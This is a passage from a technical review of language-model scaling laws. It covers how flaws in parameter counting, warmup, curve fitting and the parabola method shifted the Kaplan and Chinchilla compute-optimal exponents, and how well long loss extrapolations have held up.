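In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues looked for such flaws by imitating the 2020 study and then correcting it step by step. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two collections of web text. They aimed to reproduce the exponent of 0.88 from Kaplan and colleagues' raw runs, because the published 0.73 includes a correction for batch size.

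The table gives the exponent after each step, with its 95% interval.

| Setup | a on OpenWebText2 | a on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the 2020 study | 0.864 (0.82 to 0.90) | 0.835 (0.82 to 0.85) |
| Last layer counted | 0.699 (0.66 to 0.72) | 0.706 (0.69 to 0.72) |
| Warmup shortened as well | 0.603 (0.57 to 0.63) | 0.602 (0.59 to 0.62) |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run as well | 0.574 (0.54 to 0.61) | 0.571 (0.56 to 0.59) |
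| Last layer, warmup and tuned optimizer, without decay | 0.518 (0.49 to 0.54) | 0.497 (0.49 to 0.50) |

On RefinedWeb, counting the last layer lowers the exponent by 0.13, shortening the warmup lowers it by 0.10, and tuning the optimizer lowers it by about 0.11.

Kaplan and colleagues did not count the parameters in the last layer, which converts the model's internal vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. In the imitation, leaving them out understates the size of the largest models by about 10% and that of the smallest by about 90%. It understates their compute by the same percentages, because compute is 6 × N × D. On a graph of ln N against ln C, the points for small models therefore move down and to the left by equal distances, which pulls the slope towards 1. As a rough illustration, if the true exponent were 0.50 over a thousandfold range of compute, with 90% of the parameters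 missing at the bottom and 10% at the top, the measured exponent would be 0.62.

The 2020 study also gave every model a warmup of 3,000 updates, or 1.57 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, any run below about 7 × 10^17 FLOP would end before its warmup did. Small models had to train on more text than was worthwhile to get past the warmup. The best models at small budgets therefore looked smaller than they should have, and the line through them rose too steeply. Porian and colleagues fixed this by giving each model as many warmup tokens as it had parameters.

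A related problem was that the fixed batch of about half a million tokens left the best small models with only a few hundred updates. Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size and learning rate on models of up to 108 million parameters and extrapolated the settings to larger ones. They also had to change one of the optimizer's averaging settings because its usual value worked badly with small batches.

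Hoffmann and colleagues had instead blamed the disagreement on learning-rate decay. The 2020 study spread this decay over 131 billion tokens, although at the budgets in the reproduction, the best training length was never more than 10 billion. But matching the decay to the length of each run lowered the exponent a by only 0.03, and the tuned runs reached 0.50 with no decay. Decay lowers the loss, especially at larger budgets, but it has little effect on the best split between parameters and tokens.

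The exponent falls by about 0.34 from the top of the table to the bottom, even though every row comes from a nearly perfect straight line, with an R² of at least 0.993, and no interval is wider than 0.08. A reader could not have told from the straightness of the line or the width of the interval that anything was wrong.

Porian and colleagues also roughly reproduced the published 0.73, getting 0.717 when they kept their tuned settings but restored the miscount and the long warmup. Kaplan and colleagues' correction for batch size therefore seems to have worked, and the miscount and the warmup account for most of the remaining disagreement.

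These experiments may also explain why the 2020 exponent for the loss has held up better than the one for model size. The long warmup and the large batches raised the loss of small runs, in some cases by up to half a nat each, while leaving a layer out of the compute count made those runs seem to use less compute than they did. The two errors nearly cancelled on a graph of loss against compute, where the curve from the uncorrected setup closely overlaps the fully corrected one. Porian and colleagues suggest this was a coincidence.

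The agreement with Chinchilla could be partly circular, because the researchers tuned the settings on runs with 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio associated with Chinchilla. They estimate that tuning separately for every ratio would change little. They also note that their original settings had favoured small models with more tokens per parameter, so tuning could improve those models less.

### Counting parameters

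Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, came close to 0.73 by changing only how they counted parameters and which model sizes they included. They started from the Chinchilla loss formula and worked out what Hoffmann and colleagues would have found if they had left out the embedding parameters. They related the two counts by

N_total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N leaves out the embeddings. The embeddings grow in proportion to the model's width. If depth and width grow together, width is proportional to the cube root of N. By this formula, embeddings make up more than 99% of a model with 768 other parameters, half of one with about 10 million, and 3.5% of one with 1.5 billion.

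Because that share changes with size, the best N is no longer an exact power of compute. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, the local exponent is 0.76 for the smallest models, rises somewhat around 10 million parameters, and falls to 0.51 for very large models. Pearce and Song simulated 20 models over the range of sizes in the 2020 study and fitted a single power law, which had an exponent of 0.78 with the refitted constants and 0.74 with the original ones.

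They checked this by training five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. When they used the best learning rate for each model, the exponent stayed between 0.46 and 0.49 across decay schedules. Using the same learning rate for every model raised it to 0.58.

The two papers' results don't fully agree. Pearce and Song get an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78 from the miscount alone, while Porian and colleagues got only 0.717 from the miscount and the long warmup together. The range of models may explain the difference, since Pearce and Song's simulation included models with as few as 790 parameters, while the smallest model Porian and colleagues trained had 5 million. The miscount was probably the largest single cause, but its share depends on which models a study includes.

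### An interval that was far too narrow

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a in three ways. They followed models of fixed sizes through training and picked the best one at each budget. They also fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget, and fitted their loss formula to all the runs at once. Fitting the loss formula gave an interval for a of 0.454 to 0.455, which excluded the estimates of about 0.50 from the other two methods.

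Besiroglu and colleagues refit the formula to 240 runs and got 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018 from 4,000 bootstrap resamples. An 80% interval is then about 0.046 wide, which is 46 times the published width (they round this up to 50). Intervals narrow with the square root of the number of runs, so matching the published width would take 2,500 (50²) times as many runs. That is about 600,000 runs, or 508,000 without the rounding, but the original study probably had fewer than 500.

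Besiroglu and colleagues report that a lead author on the 2022 paper has since explained what went wrong. The program that searched for the best constants averaged the fitting error over the runs instead of adding it up. This made each improvement look hundreds of times smaller, so the program stopped before it had found the best fit. The bootstrap refits also stopped early, each close to where it had started, so they hardly differed from one another and the interval was tiny.

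This formula is particularly prone to the problem. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated runs without noise and measured how sharply the fitting error curves in different directions around the best fit. The curvature was about 3.5 × 10^11 times greater in the steepest direction than in the flattest. The steep directions mostly change the exponents, α and β, while the flattest ones mostly change the constants A and B, so a program can find the exponents and stop before it has finished adjusting the constants. Their remedy is to have the program search only over α and β, and to use ordinary least squares to calculate E, A and B exactly for each pair it tries. This reduces the ratio to about 11.

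### The cost of rounding

The 2022 paper rounds α and β to 0.34 and 0.28, which changes the best model size calculated from them. The next table gives that size for Chinchilla's budget, 5.88 × 10^23 FLOP, using each set of constants.

| Constants | a | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as printed | 0.452 | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
| Original, before rounding | 0.456 | 41 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
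| Refit | 0.513 | 73 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |

Rounding changes each exponent by at most 2%, but it raises the recommended ratio from 59 to 93 tokens per parameter. The effect is this large because the formula raises token counts in the trillions to the power β. At 3 × 10^12 tokens, rounding β alone changes the data term by 15%. The rounded and unrounded constants also both imply a value of a outside the published interval.

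Besiroglu and colleagues summarise the original fit as recommending about 70 tokens per parameter. With the unrounded constants, the recommended ratio rises slowly with compute and reaches 70 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter, so they didn't follow their own formula.

Rounding accounts for 87% of the gap in log-likelihood (a measure of how well a formula fits the data) between the printed constants and the refit. But early stopping distorted the recommendation more, since correcting it lowers the ratio from 59 to 18.

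Even a correctly fitted formula leaves the best model size very uncertain. For budgets of 10^26 FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues consider ratios from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter consistent with their refit.

### A second reading of the Chinchilla runs

Besiroglu and colleagues read losses from colours, so they could recover each one only to within about 0.01 nats. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, removed most of that uncertainty by using a different graph from the same study. Many scientific graphs are stored as drawing instructions that contain the coordinates of every point. Sun and Xiao's program read the coordinates of 115 runs and used the marks on the axes to convert them into losses and model sizes. Their refit of the loss formula gave a as about 0.50, with an interval about 0.045 wide.

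This rules out careless reading of the graph as the reason for the wider interval, but it can't reveal faults in the original training runs, because both reconstructions rely on those runs.

Sun and Xiao offer another explanation for the narrow interval. They reproduced it by starting every bootstrap refit from the constants that best fitted the full dataset, which is a common way to save time. But this shortcut shouldn't narrow the interval if each refit runs until it finds its own best constants. It probably narrows it only when the program also stops too soon or gets stuck, so this explanation may describe much the same fault as the original author's. I give more weight to the author's account because it comes from someone who worked on the fit.

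### Miscounts that matter and miscounts that don't

The 2022 Chinchilla study also had a problem with its parameter counts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) used a standard formula to recalculate the counts from the model dimensions listed in the study. Their counts differed from the published ones for all 50 models, by 7.4% on average and by as much as 15.2%. But when they refitted the loss formula with the recalculated counts, its constants did not change significantly, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter.

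Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately distorted the counts to find out when a miscount would matter. Multiplying every count by the same factor moves all the points sideways by the same distance on a logarithmic axis. This changes the fitted A but leaves α almost unchanged. The recommended ratio is then wrong by a constant factor across budgets, but its trend is right.

Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters does change the trend, because it is a larger share of a small model's parameters than of a large one's. The fitted α rose from 0.199 when about 40 million parameters were subtracted from each model to 0.481 when 40 million were added. With the refit's β of 0.366, a would fall from 0.65 to 0.43. These distortions are severe, since the smallest model has only 42 million parameters. But they help explain the 2020 result, because leaving out the embeddings also removes a larger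 share of a small model's parameters and pushes a upwards.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can still rely on Chinchilla's advice. Their tests support this conclusion if the errors are in the parameter counts, particularly if the percentage error is similar at every model size. The tests don't cover errors in the losses, such as those caused by poor tuning.

### Bias in the parabola method

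Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek and many other groups have used the parabola method. At each budget, they train models of several sizes, fit a parabola to the loss against ln N, and take its lowest point as the best size.

The true curve is close to a parabola only near its minimum. Under the Chinchilla formula, the loss rises on one side because the model is too small and on the other because it has too little data. These two penalties grow at different rates unless α equals β, so the curve is lopsided and the parabola's lowest point is in the wrong place. Suppose the researchers train 15 models, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale between 1/k and k times the best size. If we keep only the first lopsided term of the curve, the error in ln N is about

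0.11 × (α − β) × (ln k)²

Compute doesn't appear in this expression, so the estimated size is wrong by the same percentage at every budget. This error moves the line of best sizes up or down but leaves its slope, a, unchanged.

Czech and colleagues found this pattern in simulations without noise. With the rounded Chinchilla exponents, the recommended number of tokens was 5.1% too low when the models ranged from a sixteenth to 16 times the best size, but only 0.3% too low when they ranged from half to twice the best size. With α three times as large as β, the errors were 23% for the wide range and 1.7% for the narrow one.

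The exponent itself becomes biased when the range of sizes is off-centre by a different amount at each budget. This can easily happen because researchers have to guess the best size before they train the models. In one simulation with the more lopsided curve, the centre of the range was correct at the smallest budget but drifted to three times the correct number of tokens at the largest. When Czech and colleagues extrapolated the result a thousandfold, to 10^24 FLOP, the recommended number of tokens was up to 35% off.

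They then tested the parabola method on real losses, read from a graph in Meta's paper on Llama 3. It gave the exponent Meta had reported (0.537 for tokens, so a is 0.463). At the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model, it gave an optimal token count about 60% higher than a direct fit of the loss formula to the same points. If the direct fit is right, using the parabola method's token count would waste 6.5% of the compute, worth about $1.4 million, with a 90% interval of $0.4 million to $2.9 million.

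That waste probably has little to do with the lopsided curve, because α and β are nearly equal in the fit to the Llama 3 data. Simulating such a curve with narrow, drifting ranges gave a waste of only 0.2%. Irregularities in the actual experiment seem to matter much more. When Czech and colleagues removed off-centre points and budgets where the curve was too flat to have a clear minimum, the two methods nearly agreed. The same cleaning worked less well on the Chinchilla runs, where it cut the estimated waste from 37.9% to 12.5%. All these figures depend on the direct fit being correct, which is a fair assumption in a simulation that uses the Chinchilla formula but less certain for real models.

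The parabola method also uses the data less efficiently than the direct fit. Even with perfectly centred ranges and equal exponents, its estimates had about eight times the variance, so their standard errors were nearly three times as large.

### What the intervals leave out

If a study leaves the last layer out of its count, every bootstrap refit does too, so the omission adds nothing to the spread of the estimates. Porian and colleagues' interval of 0.82 to 0.85 for their imitation of the 2020 study may therefore be an accurate measure of sampling error. Someone who repeated the experiment with the same miscount, warmup and batch size would probably get about 0.835 again. But the interval doesn't account for errors in the procedure itself.

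Choices made after training can have similar effects. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a at 0.513 after leaving out five runs with unusually high losses, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Their appendix reports that including these runs gives 0.512, but the exponents listed there, 0.345 for α and 0.452 for β, imply 0.567. Czech and colleagues fitted 217 of the Chinchilla runs and got between 0.557 and 0.567, depending on how they measured the fitting error, which suggests that 0.567 is the correct figure. It is three standard errors above 0.513.

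Some of the disagreement between studies may also come from real differences in the training text. DeepSeek used the parabola method on three datasets and got exponents of 0.450, 0.524 and 0.578. It attributed the spread to data quality, with better text favouring larger models. The 0.578 came from OpenWebText2, but Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on the same collection, with an interval of 0.49 to 0.54. They suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the text, because the collection has only about 30 billion tokens, but they haven't tested this.

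## How different can forecasts be when the fits are equally good?

Two people can fit the same formula to the same runs, get almost the same fitting error, and still disagree widely about how much compute a given loss requires. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) found that such estimates differed by 14-fold to 146-fold on four published scaling ladders when extrapolated to 300 times the compute of the largest run. The estimates probably differ because the runs on a ladder give little information about the loss floor.

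### Why the floor and the exponent trade off

Consider two laws for the compute-optimal loss, where x is compute in units of 10^19 FLOP:

- law 1: L = 1.40 + 1.52 × x^(−0.125)
- law 2: L = 1.80 + 1.11 × x^(−0.17)

Suppose the ladder runs from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP.

| Compute (FLOP) | Loss, law 1 | Loss, law 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.43 | 3.44 | 0.4% |
| 10^19 | 2.92 | 2.91 | 0.3% |
| 10^20 | 2.54 | 2.55 | 0.4% |
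| 10^22 | 2.04 | 2.14 | 5.0% |
| 10^23 | 1.88 | 2.03 | 8.0% |
| 10^25 | 1.67 | 1.91 | 14% |

On the ladder, the two laws never differ by more than 0.5%, so both would fit runs with 1% scatter about equally well. Beyond the ladder, their predictions diverge. Law 1 predicts that 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP is enough to reach the loss that law 2 predicts for 10^25 FLOP, which is about 150 times more compute. Law 1 also predicts a loss of 1.75 nats at 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, while under law 2 the loss never falls that low with any amount of compute.

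The laws predict nearly the same losses on the ladder because their slopes there are nearly equal. The slope in nats is the exponent multiplied by the reducible loss. In the middle of the ladder, that is 0.125 × 1.52 = 0.190 for law 1 and 0.17 × 1.11 = 0.189 for law 2. A lower floor leaves more reducible loss, so a smaller exponent produces the same slope.

The laws still differ in how quickly the improvements shrink. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 75% as much as the one before under law 1, and by 68% as much under law 2. On the ladder, the loss falls by 0.51 nats and then 0.38 under law 1, and by 0.53 and then 0.36 under law 2. The corresponding drops differ by little more than 0.02 nats, the variation Kaplan and colleagues expected from a change of random seed alone.

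When the exponent changes, the prefactor has to change with it. The change looks small here because x equals 1 in the middle of the ladder. If we measure compute in single FLOP instead, the prefactors become about 360 and 1,900. The refit of the Chinchilla runs raised B fivefold in the same way. A prefactor can change this much without the curve moving much where the runs are.

*A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) goes further and argues that the floor and the number describing the curve's shape are one degree of freedom, so a fitted floor doesn't measure the true floor. Data with enough range and precision would determine the floor, but only if the usual formula is exactly right.

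### The standard fitting procedure

Most researchers who fit the full Chinchilla formula, with its five constants, follow the method of Hoffmann and colleagues. For each run they take the residual z, the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses. They then score it with the Huber loss, which is

- z²/2 if z is no larger than δ in either direction
- δ × (|z| − δ/2) otherwise

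with δ = 0.001. The average score over all the runs is the fitting error. Small residuals count by their square and larger ones only in proportion to their size, which stops one bad run from dragging the whole curve towards it. Since δ corresponds to a miss of 0.1% and real scatter is often nearer 1%, the method comes close to minimising the average percentage miss.

The fitting error has several local minima, and a search that only ever lowers the error can stop at one that isn't the lowest. The original method therefore starts from a grid of five values for the floor, six for each prefactor and five for each exponent, or 4,500 starting points. It runs a standard local search from each and returns the fit with the lowest error.

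Mlodozeniec and Frei point out that this procedure doesn't show how far its answer is from the best possible fit, or reveal other fits that are nearly as good. They call the second problem a Rashomon effect, a term the statistician Leo Breiman used in 2001 for cases where many different models fit the same data about equally well.

### A ladder built to be ambiguous

Their clearest example uses synthetic data. They generated ten runs between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOP from two power laws joined end to end, with an exponent of 0.47 below 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP and 0.33 above it. They added 2% noise, then fitted a single power law with a floor using two searches, one starting near the constants of each piece.

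The two fits had fitting errors that differed by less than 0.12%. At 3 × 10^23 FLOP, 300 times the compute of the largest run, one fit predicted that reaching a given loss would take 74.6 times as much compute as the other predicted. Every fit within 1% of the lowest possible fitting error predicted a loss between 0.120 and 0.239 at that scale.

The true loss is below that band. The formula that generated the data has no floor, so it gives a loss of 0.045 at 3 × 10^23 FLOP. In the fitted law, the change of exponent appears as the start of levelling off, so even the lowest prediction among its near-best fits is more than twice the true loss. A band of equally good fits includes only the curves that one formula can produce.

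A plot of the residuals should have raised doubts about the formula, because the reported fitting error implies that the fits miss the points by about 6% on average, three times the noise. Mlodozeniec and Frei designed the data to produce near ties, so their example shows that near ties can extrapolate very differently, but not how often this happens with real ladders.

### How the search proves that it missed nothing

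To claim that a fit is within 1% of the best possible, they had to rule out every better one. Their method, branch and bound, eliminates whole ranges of constants at once. It begins by rewriting the law as

L = E + P × r^s

where P is the reducible loss of the smallest run, r is e^(−exponent), and s is the natural logarithm of a run's compute divided by the smallest run's. In this form, raising E, P or r never lowers the predicted loss of any run on the ladder. The search then works as follows:

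1. Take a "box", meaning a range for each constant. Setting every constant to its lowest value gives the lowest loss that any law in the box can predict for each run, and setting them all to their highest values gives the highest.
2. If a run's measured loss is outside that range, every law in the box misses it by at least the distance to the range. These unavoidable misses give a minimum fitting error for the whole box.
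3. If that minimum is worse than the best fit found so far, discard the box.
4. Otherwise, cut the box in half across its widest side and test both halves.
5. Stop when the best fit found is within the chosen tolerance of the lowest minimum among the remaining boxes.

Suppose the smallest run used 10^18 FLOP and a box contains all laws with a floor of 1.0 to 1.2 nats, a P of 2.2 to 2.4 and an exponent of 0.20 to 0.25. For the smallest run, these laws predict losses between 3.2 and 3.6 nats, which is compatible with a measured loss of 3.43. For a run at 10^20 FLOP, they predict between 1.70 and 2.16 nats. If the measured loss there is 2.54, every law in the box is at least 0.38 nats too low, and the search can drop them all without testing them one by one.

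A variant of the search finds the highest and lowest forecasts among all the laws that fit nearly as well as the best one. With three constants, each search took less than a minute. The worst-case computing time grows exponentially with the number of constants, and the researchers did not have enough computing power to find the forecast ranges for five constants at the tolerances that matter. The proof also covers only the range of constants that the search starts with, one formula, and one way of scoring the errors.

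### Four real ladders

Mlodozeniec and Frei fitted the five-constant Chinchilla formula to real data from four existing ladders. For two of them, from the Chinchilla and Llama 3 studies, other researchers had read the losses from published graphs.

| Ladder | Runs fitted | Compute range (FLOP) | 300 times the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's models trained on DCLM web text | 149 | 1.1 × 10^18 to 3.8 × 10^22 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
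| Delphi, an open set of models | 81 | 3.3 × 10^18 to 3.6 × 10^20 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 123 | 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 | 9 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3 | 133 | 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 | 3 × 10^24 |

They ran the standard procedure from 3,125 starting points, close to the usual number, and recorded the fitting error of the result. Then they searched for other constants that fitted at least as well and gave the highest or lowest forecast loss at 300 times the largest run, assuming 20 tokens per parameter. Between these two extremes, the compute needed to reach a target loss differed by a factor of 14 on the ladder with the narrowest range of forecasts and 146 on the ladder with the widest.

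The forecasts differ much less in loss, because the curve is nearly flat at that scale. Under the original Chinchilla law, cutting compute from 9 × 10^23 FLOP by a factor of 14 raises the loss by 5.5%, and cutting it by a factor of 146 raises the loss by 13%.

Part of the range comes from poor optimisation. The branch-and-bound search showed that the standard fits had fitting errors between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible. At 180% above, the error is nearly three times the minimum, so many laws that count as "at least as good" as the standard fit are ones a better search would reject. Using more starting points usually narrowed the range, but on the Llama 3 ladder, a search from 32 starting points found a better fit than one from 3,125.

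Another limitation has the opposite effect. Certified five-constant bands required too much computation, so the researchers found the extremes by local search from 20 starting points, which can miss more extreme fits. For a given fitting error, the true bands are at least as wide as the published ones. The factors of 14 and 146 therefore describe how loosely the standard procedure, as people use it, constrains a forecast. Perfect optimisation would narrow them by an unknown amount.

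Czech and colleagues' method of searching only over the exponents works for squared errors but doesn't carry over directly to the Huber loss on logarithms. Mlodozeniec and Frei report, as an informal observation, that the logarithmic version extrapolates better, but neither loss removes ambiguity in the data.

### A tolerance is not a confidence level

The band on the synthetic ladder is far narrower than a 95% interval would be, because it includes only laws "within 1% of the best fit", a tolerance unrelated to a 99% interval. Ordinary least squares gives a rough comparison, although it scores misses differently. With ten runs and three constants, a 95% interval for a forecast includes every law whose squared error is up to about 80% above the minimum. A tolerance of 1% corresponds to only about a quarter of a standard error either way.

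The cut-off for a 95% interval shrinks as the number of runs grows. With 81 to 149 runs and five constants, it is roughly 3 to 5% above the minimum. The thresholds on the real ladders ranged from 2% to 180%, so some of the published bands may be narrower than a 95% interval and others much wider. Their widths therefore can't be compared directly.

The bands also leave out variation between seeds. Each point on these ladders is one training run with one random seed, and the analysis takes the measured losses as given. Retraining the whole ladder with new seeds would shift both the best fit and the set of fits near it.

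The independent samples in *Small-Scale Experiments*, whose fitted floors varied so widely, include some of that missing variation. Yet the study's forecasts were very accurate over a moderate distance: a law fitted to models of 4 to 34 million parameters predicted the losses of models with 268 million, trained with 64 times the compute, with a typical error of about 0.0045 bits per character. A successful test at that distance is good evidence that the curve is accurate nearby, but very weak evidence that the fitted floor is correct.

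### When the floor decides the winner

If researchers extend the curves of two designs far enough, they end up comparing two estimates of the floor. *Small-Scale Experiments* gives an example with normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside a transformer. Pre-norm designs put these layers before each main operation, and post-norm designs put them after. When each design had its own floor, the fits predicted that post-norm would overtake pre-norm beyond the tested sizes, but when both shared a floor, pre-norm stayed ahead.

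The held-out models didn't show which way of fitting was better, because both predicted models with 134 million parameters about equally well from models with 4 and 34 million. The study pooled all three sizes for the final comparison, but the usual formula has three constants (the floor, A and α), so no size was left to check them. The study favours pre-norm because it did better within the tested range and was easier to tune, which are sounder reasons than either extrapolation.

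A similar assumption supports a forecast about models that process images. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compares models that use a pretrained network to interpret images with models that learn directly from pixels. The models that learn from pixels had a higher loss on image-and-text data at every budget tested, but their loss fell faster as the budget grew. The fitted curves cross at 6.1 × 10^21 FLOP, with an 80% interval from 4.2 × 10^21 to 10^22.

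That projection assumes that the floor depends only on the data and is therefore the same for both designs. This is plausible, since both learn from the same mixture. But if the design that learns from pixels had even a slightly higher floor, the crossing would come later or not at all, and the interval doesn't include this possibility.

### What narrows the range

A longer ladder helps most. The effect of a difference in curvature between two laws grows with the square of the ladder's length, so doubling the number of decades makes it roughly four times as large. When the fit includes a floor, ending the nine-run ladder at 10^20 FLOP instead of 10^22 raises the exponent's standard error from 0.017 to about 0.05. Matching the longer ladder's precision within the shorter range would take about ten times as many runs.

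Runs close to levelling off are valuable for the same reason. Laws 1 and 2 differ by 2.3% at 10^21 FLOP and 5% at 10^22, so with 1% scatter a single run at 10^22 would probably separate them. Zhao and Ren recommend holding out some scales and repeating seeds before relying on a fit to commit a larger budget, and checking the residuals for trends that suggest a changing slope or floor. A held-out scale is most informative where the competing fits disagree. Mlodozeniec and Frei cite Li and colleagues (2026), who plan experiments on this basis, choosing each new run by how much uncertainty it should remove at the target scale relative to its cost.

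Observing the loss level off along one axis takes less compute. Videau and colleagues tested an L-shaped set of runs, with small models trained on many amounts of text and models of many sizes trained on little text. A small model given ever more text approaches a loss that depends only on its size, which isolates the size term. The L-shaped set used about a fifth of the compute of their full grid.

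The saving depended on the formula. For three much larger models, trained with about 10^22 FLOP each, switching to the L raised the average error of their own law from 0.7% to 1.2% and that of the Chinchilla formula from 5.2% to 14.6%. The better shape of their law mattered more than its extra constant, which might be expected to make the fit more ambiguous.

Knowing the floor from outside evidence would narrow the forecast even more. For the nine runs from 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP, an exact value would shrink the 95% band at 10^25 FLOP from about ±7% to about ±0.9%. But assuming a floor that is 0.1 nats too high would raise the forecast by about 0.05 nats, or 3%, which is well outside the narrower band.

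Nobody knows the floor for web text to within 0.1 nats, but an upper limit is easier to get. If a larger model of the same kind has reached 1.75 nats on the same held-out text, with the same tokenizer, the floor must be below 1.75. That measurement would rule out law 2, even if the model was trained too differently from the ladder models for its loss to be included in the fit.

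## Have long extrapolations held up when larger models were trained?

Some long extrapolations have held up. In 2026, researchers forecast the loss of a model with 25 billion parameters to within 0.2%, using about a 300th of its compute. In another 2026 test, the Chinchilla formula's predictions were off by 9% on average for runs with up to about 1,000 times the compute of any run used to fit it.

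### GPT-4 and Llama 3

OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) made this kind of forecast famous. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, then extrapolated about 13 doublings to predict GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code. On the published graph, GPT-4's loss is almost exactly on the curve. But the report gives no number for the error and expresses compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so outsiders can't check much more than the graph.

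Meta's small-scale training runs for Llama 3 (2024) went up to 10^22 FLOP, and its largest model used 3.8 × 10^25, 3,800 times as much. Meta used this extrapolation mainly to choose the model's size and the amount of training text. One large run can't show whether that choice was the best one, because nobody trains the alternatives. Even Czech and colleagues' estimate of wasted compute comes from a fitted curve rather than a second large model.

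### Delphi's forecast

Delphi is an open set of models from the Marin community, trained at budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. According to *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, Marin's description of one of the models, the team used the smaller runs to forecast the larger ones. The largest model has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. The team pre-registered its forecast, putting the number on record in advance so that it couldn't adjust it later.

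The forecast reached a little over eight doublings beyond the fit and missed the loss by at most 0.2%. With a slope of 0.05, a 0.2% miss corresponds to a difference of about 4% in compute. If the loss has a floor, the curve is flatter at this scale, so the same miss corresponds to a larger difference in compute. The two Chinchilla fits have local slopes of about 0.02 at 10^23 FLOP, which makes the difference 9% or 11%.

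Even 11% is very good, and perhaps better than the method would usually achieve. At a loss of 2 nats, 0.2% is 0.004 nats, a fifth of the random variation that Kaplan and colleagues expected between two runs of the same model. Either Delphi's runs vary much less than that or the team was somewhat lucky. If forecasts of this kind had a standard error of 1%, about one in six would still land within 0.2%. Marin trained the held-out models at 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP with several random seeds, so researchers should be able to measure how much luck was involved.

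A likely explanation for the success is that the runs were consistent. Delphi has a fixed recipe that turns a compute budget into a full set of training settings, including a learning rate that depends on the length of the run, so the large model continued the same family of experiments. Porian and colleagues' work on the 2020 study shows what can happen when the settings suit some model sizes better than others. The quality of the fit can't explain the success, because Mlodozeniec and Frei found equally good fits to the Delphi ladder whose compute estimates differed at least 14-fold at this distance.

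Marin repeated the exercise with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The model had 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, and a budget of 10^23 FLOP. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the run achieved a lower loss than the pre-registered 2.252. Lower loss is better, but the difference is still a forecasting error. With a slope of 0.05, every 0.01 below 2.252 is equivalent to about 9% more compute.

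Other work with Delphi models shows that forecasts depend heavily on the largest models in the ladder. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* studies midtraining, a later stage of training on more specialised text, and forecasts the loss on mathematical text for models at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP. The forecasts get worse if the ladder stops at 2 × 10^20 FLOP, and the fit fails if it stops much earlier. A straight line without a floor also predicts losses that are too low at large compute.

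### Where the Chinchilla formula failed

Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, first fitted the Chinchilla formula to all of the runs it was designed for, and it described their losses well. They then fitted it only to the smaller runs, so that the largest held-out run used 50 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit. The predictions for the held-out runs were noticeably worse, and they got worse still as the gap in compute grew.

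Those runs cover too narrow a range to test a long extrapolation, so Li and Maddison trained their own models, with up to 2 billion parameters, using between 9 × 10^14 and 6 × 10^19 FLOP. They also proposed a new formula, the noisy quadratic system. The table gives the average error for both formulas. The paper reports Huber losses with δ = 0.001, and dividing those by δ gives the average percentage error to within about 0.05 percentage points.

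| Models | Largest run fitted (FLOP) | Furthest held-out run | Chinchilla: fitted runs | Chinchilla: held-out runs | New formula: fitted runs | New formula: held-out runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia type | 6 × 10^16 | 1,024× | 0.8% | 9.0% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| Pythia type | 9 × 10^17 | 64× | 1.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Llama type | 1.6 × 10^17 | 6× | 0.7% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 2.9% |

With a slope of 0.05, a 9.0% miss is equivalent to a factor of 6 in compute, a 5.6% miss to a factor of 3.1, and a 2.5% miss to a factor of 1.6. Each percentage is an average over several extrapolation distances. In the first row, the held-out runs used about 70 to 1,000 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit.

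Li and Maddison also removed the largest runs from the fit step by step. The Chinchilla formula extrapolated about as well as the new one up to about 20×, but got worse quickly from about 100×. The new formula held up until about 4,000×, beyond which only two compute budgets remained to fit.

The new formula treats training as a search along an endless list of directions, ranked by importance:

L = E + Σ(n > N) P/n^p + Σ(n ≤ N) (P/n^p) × (1 − Q/n^q)^(2K) + noise

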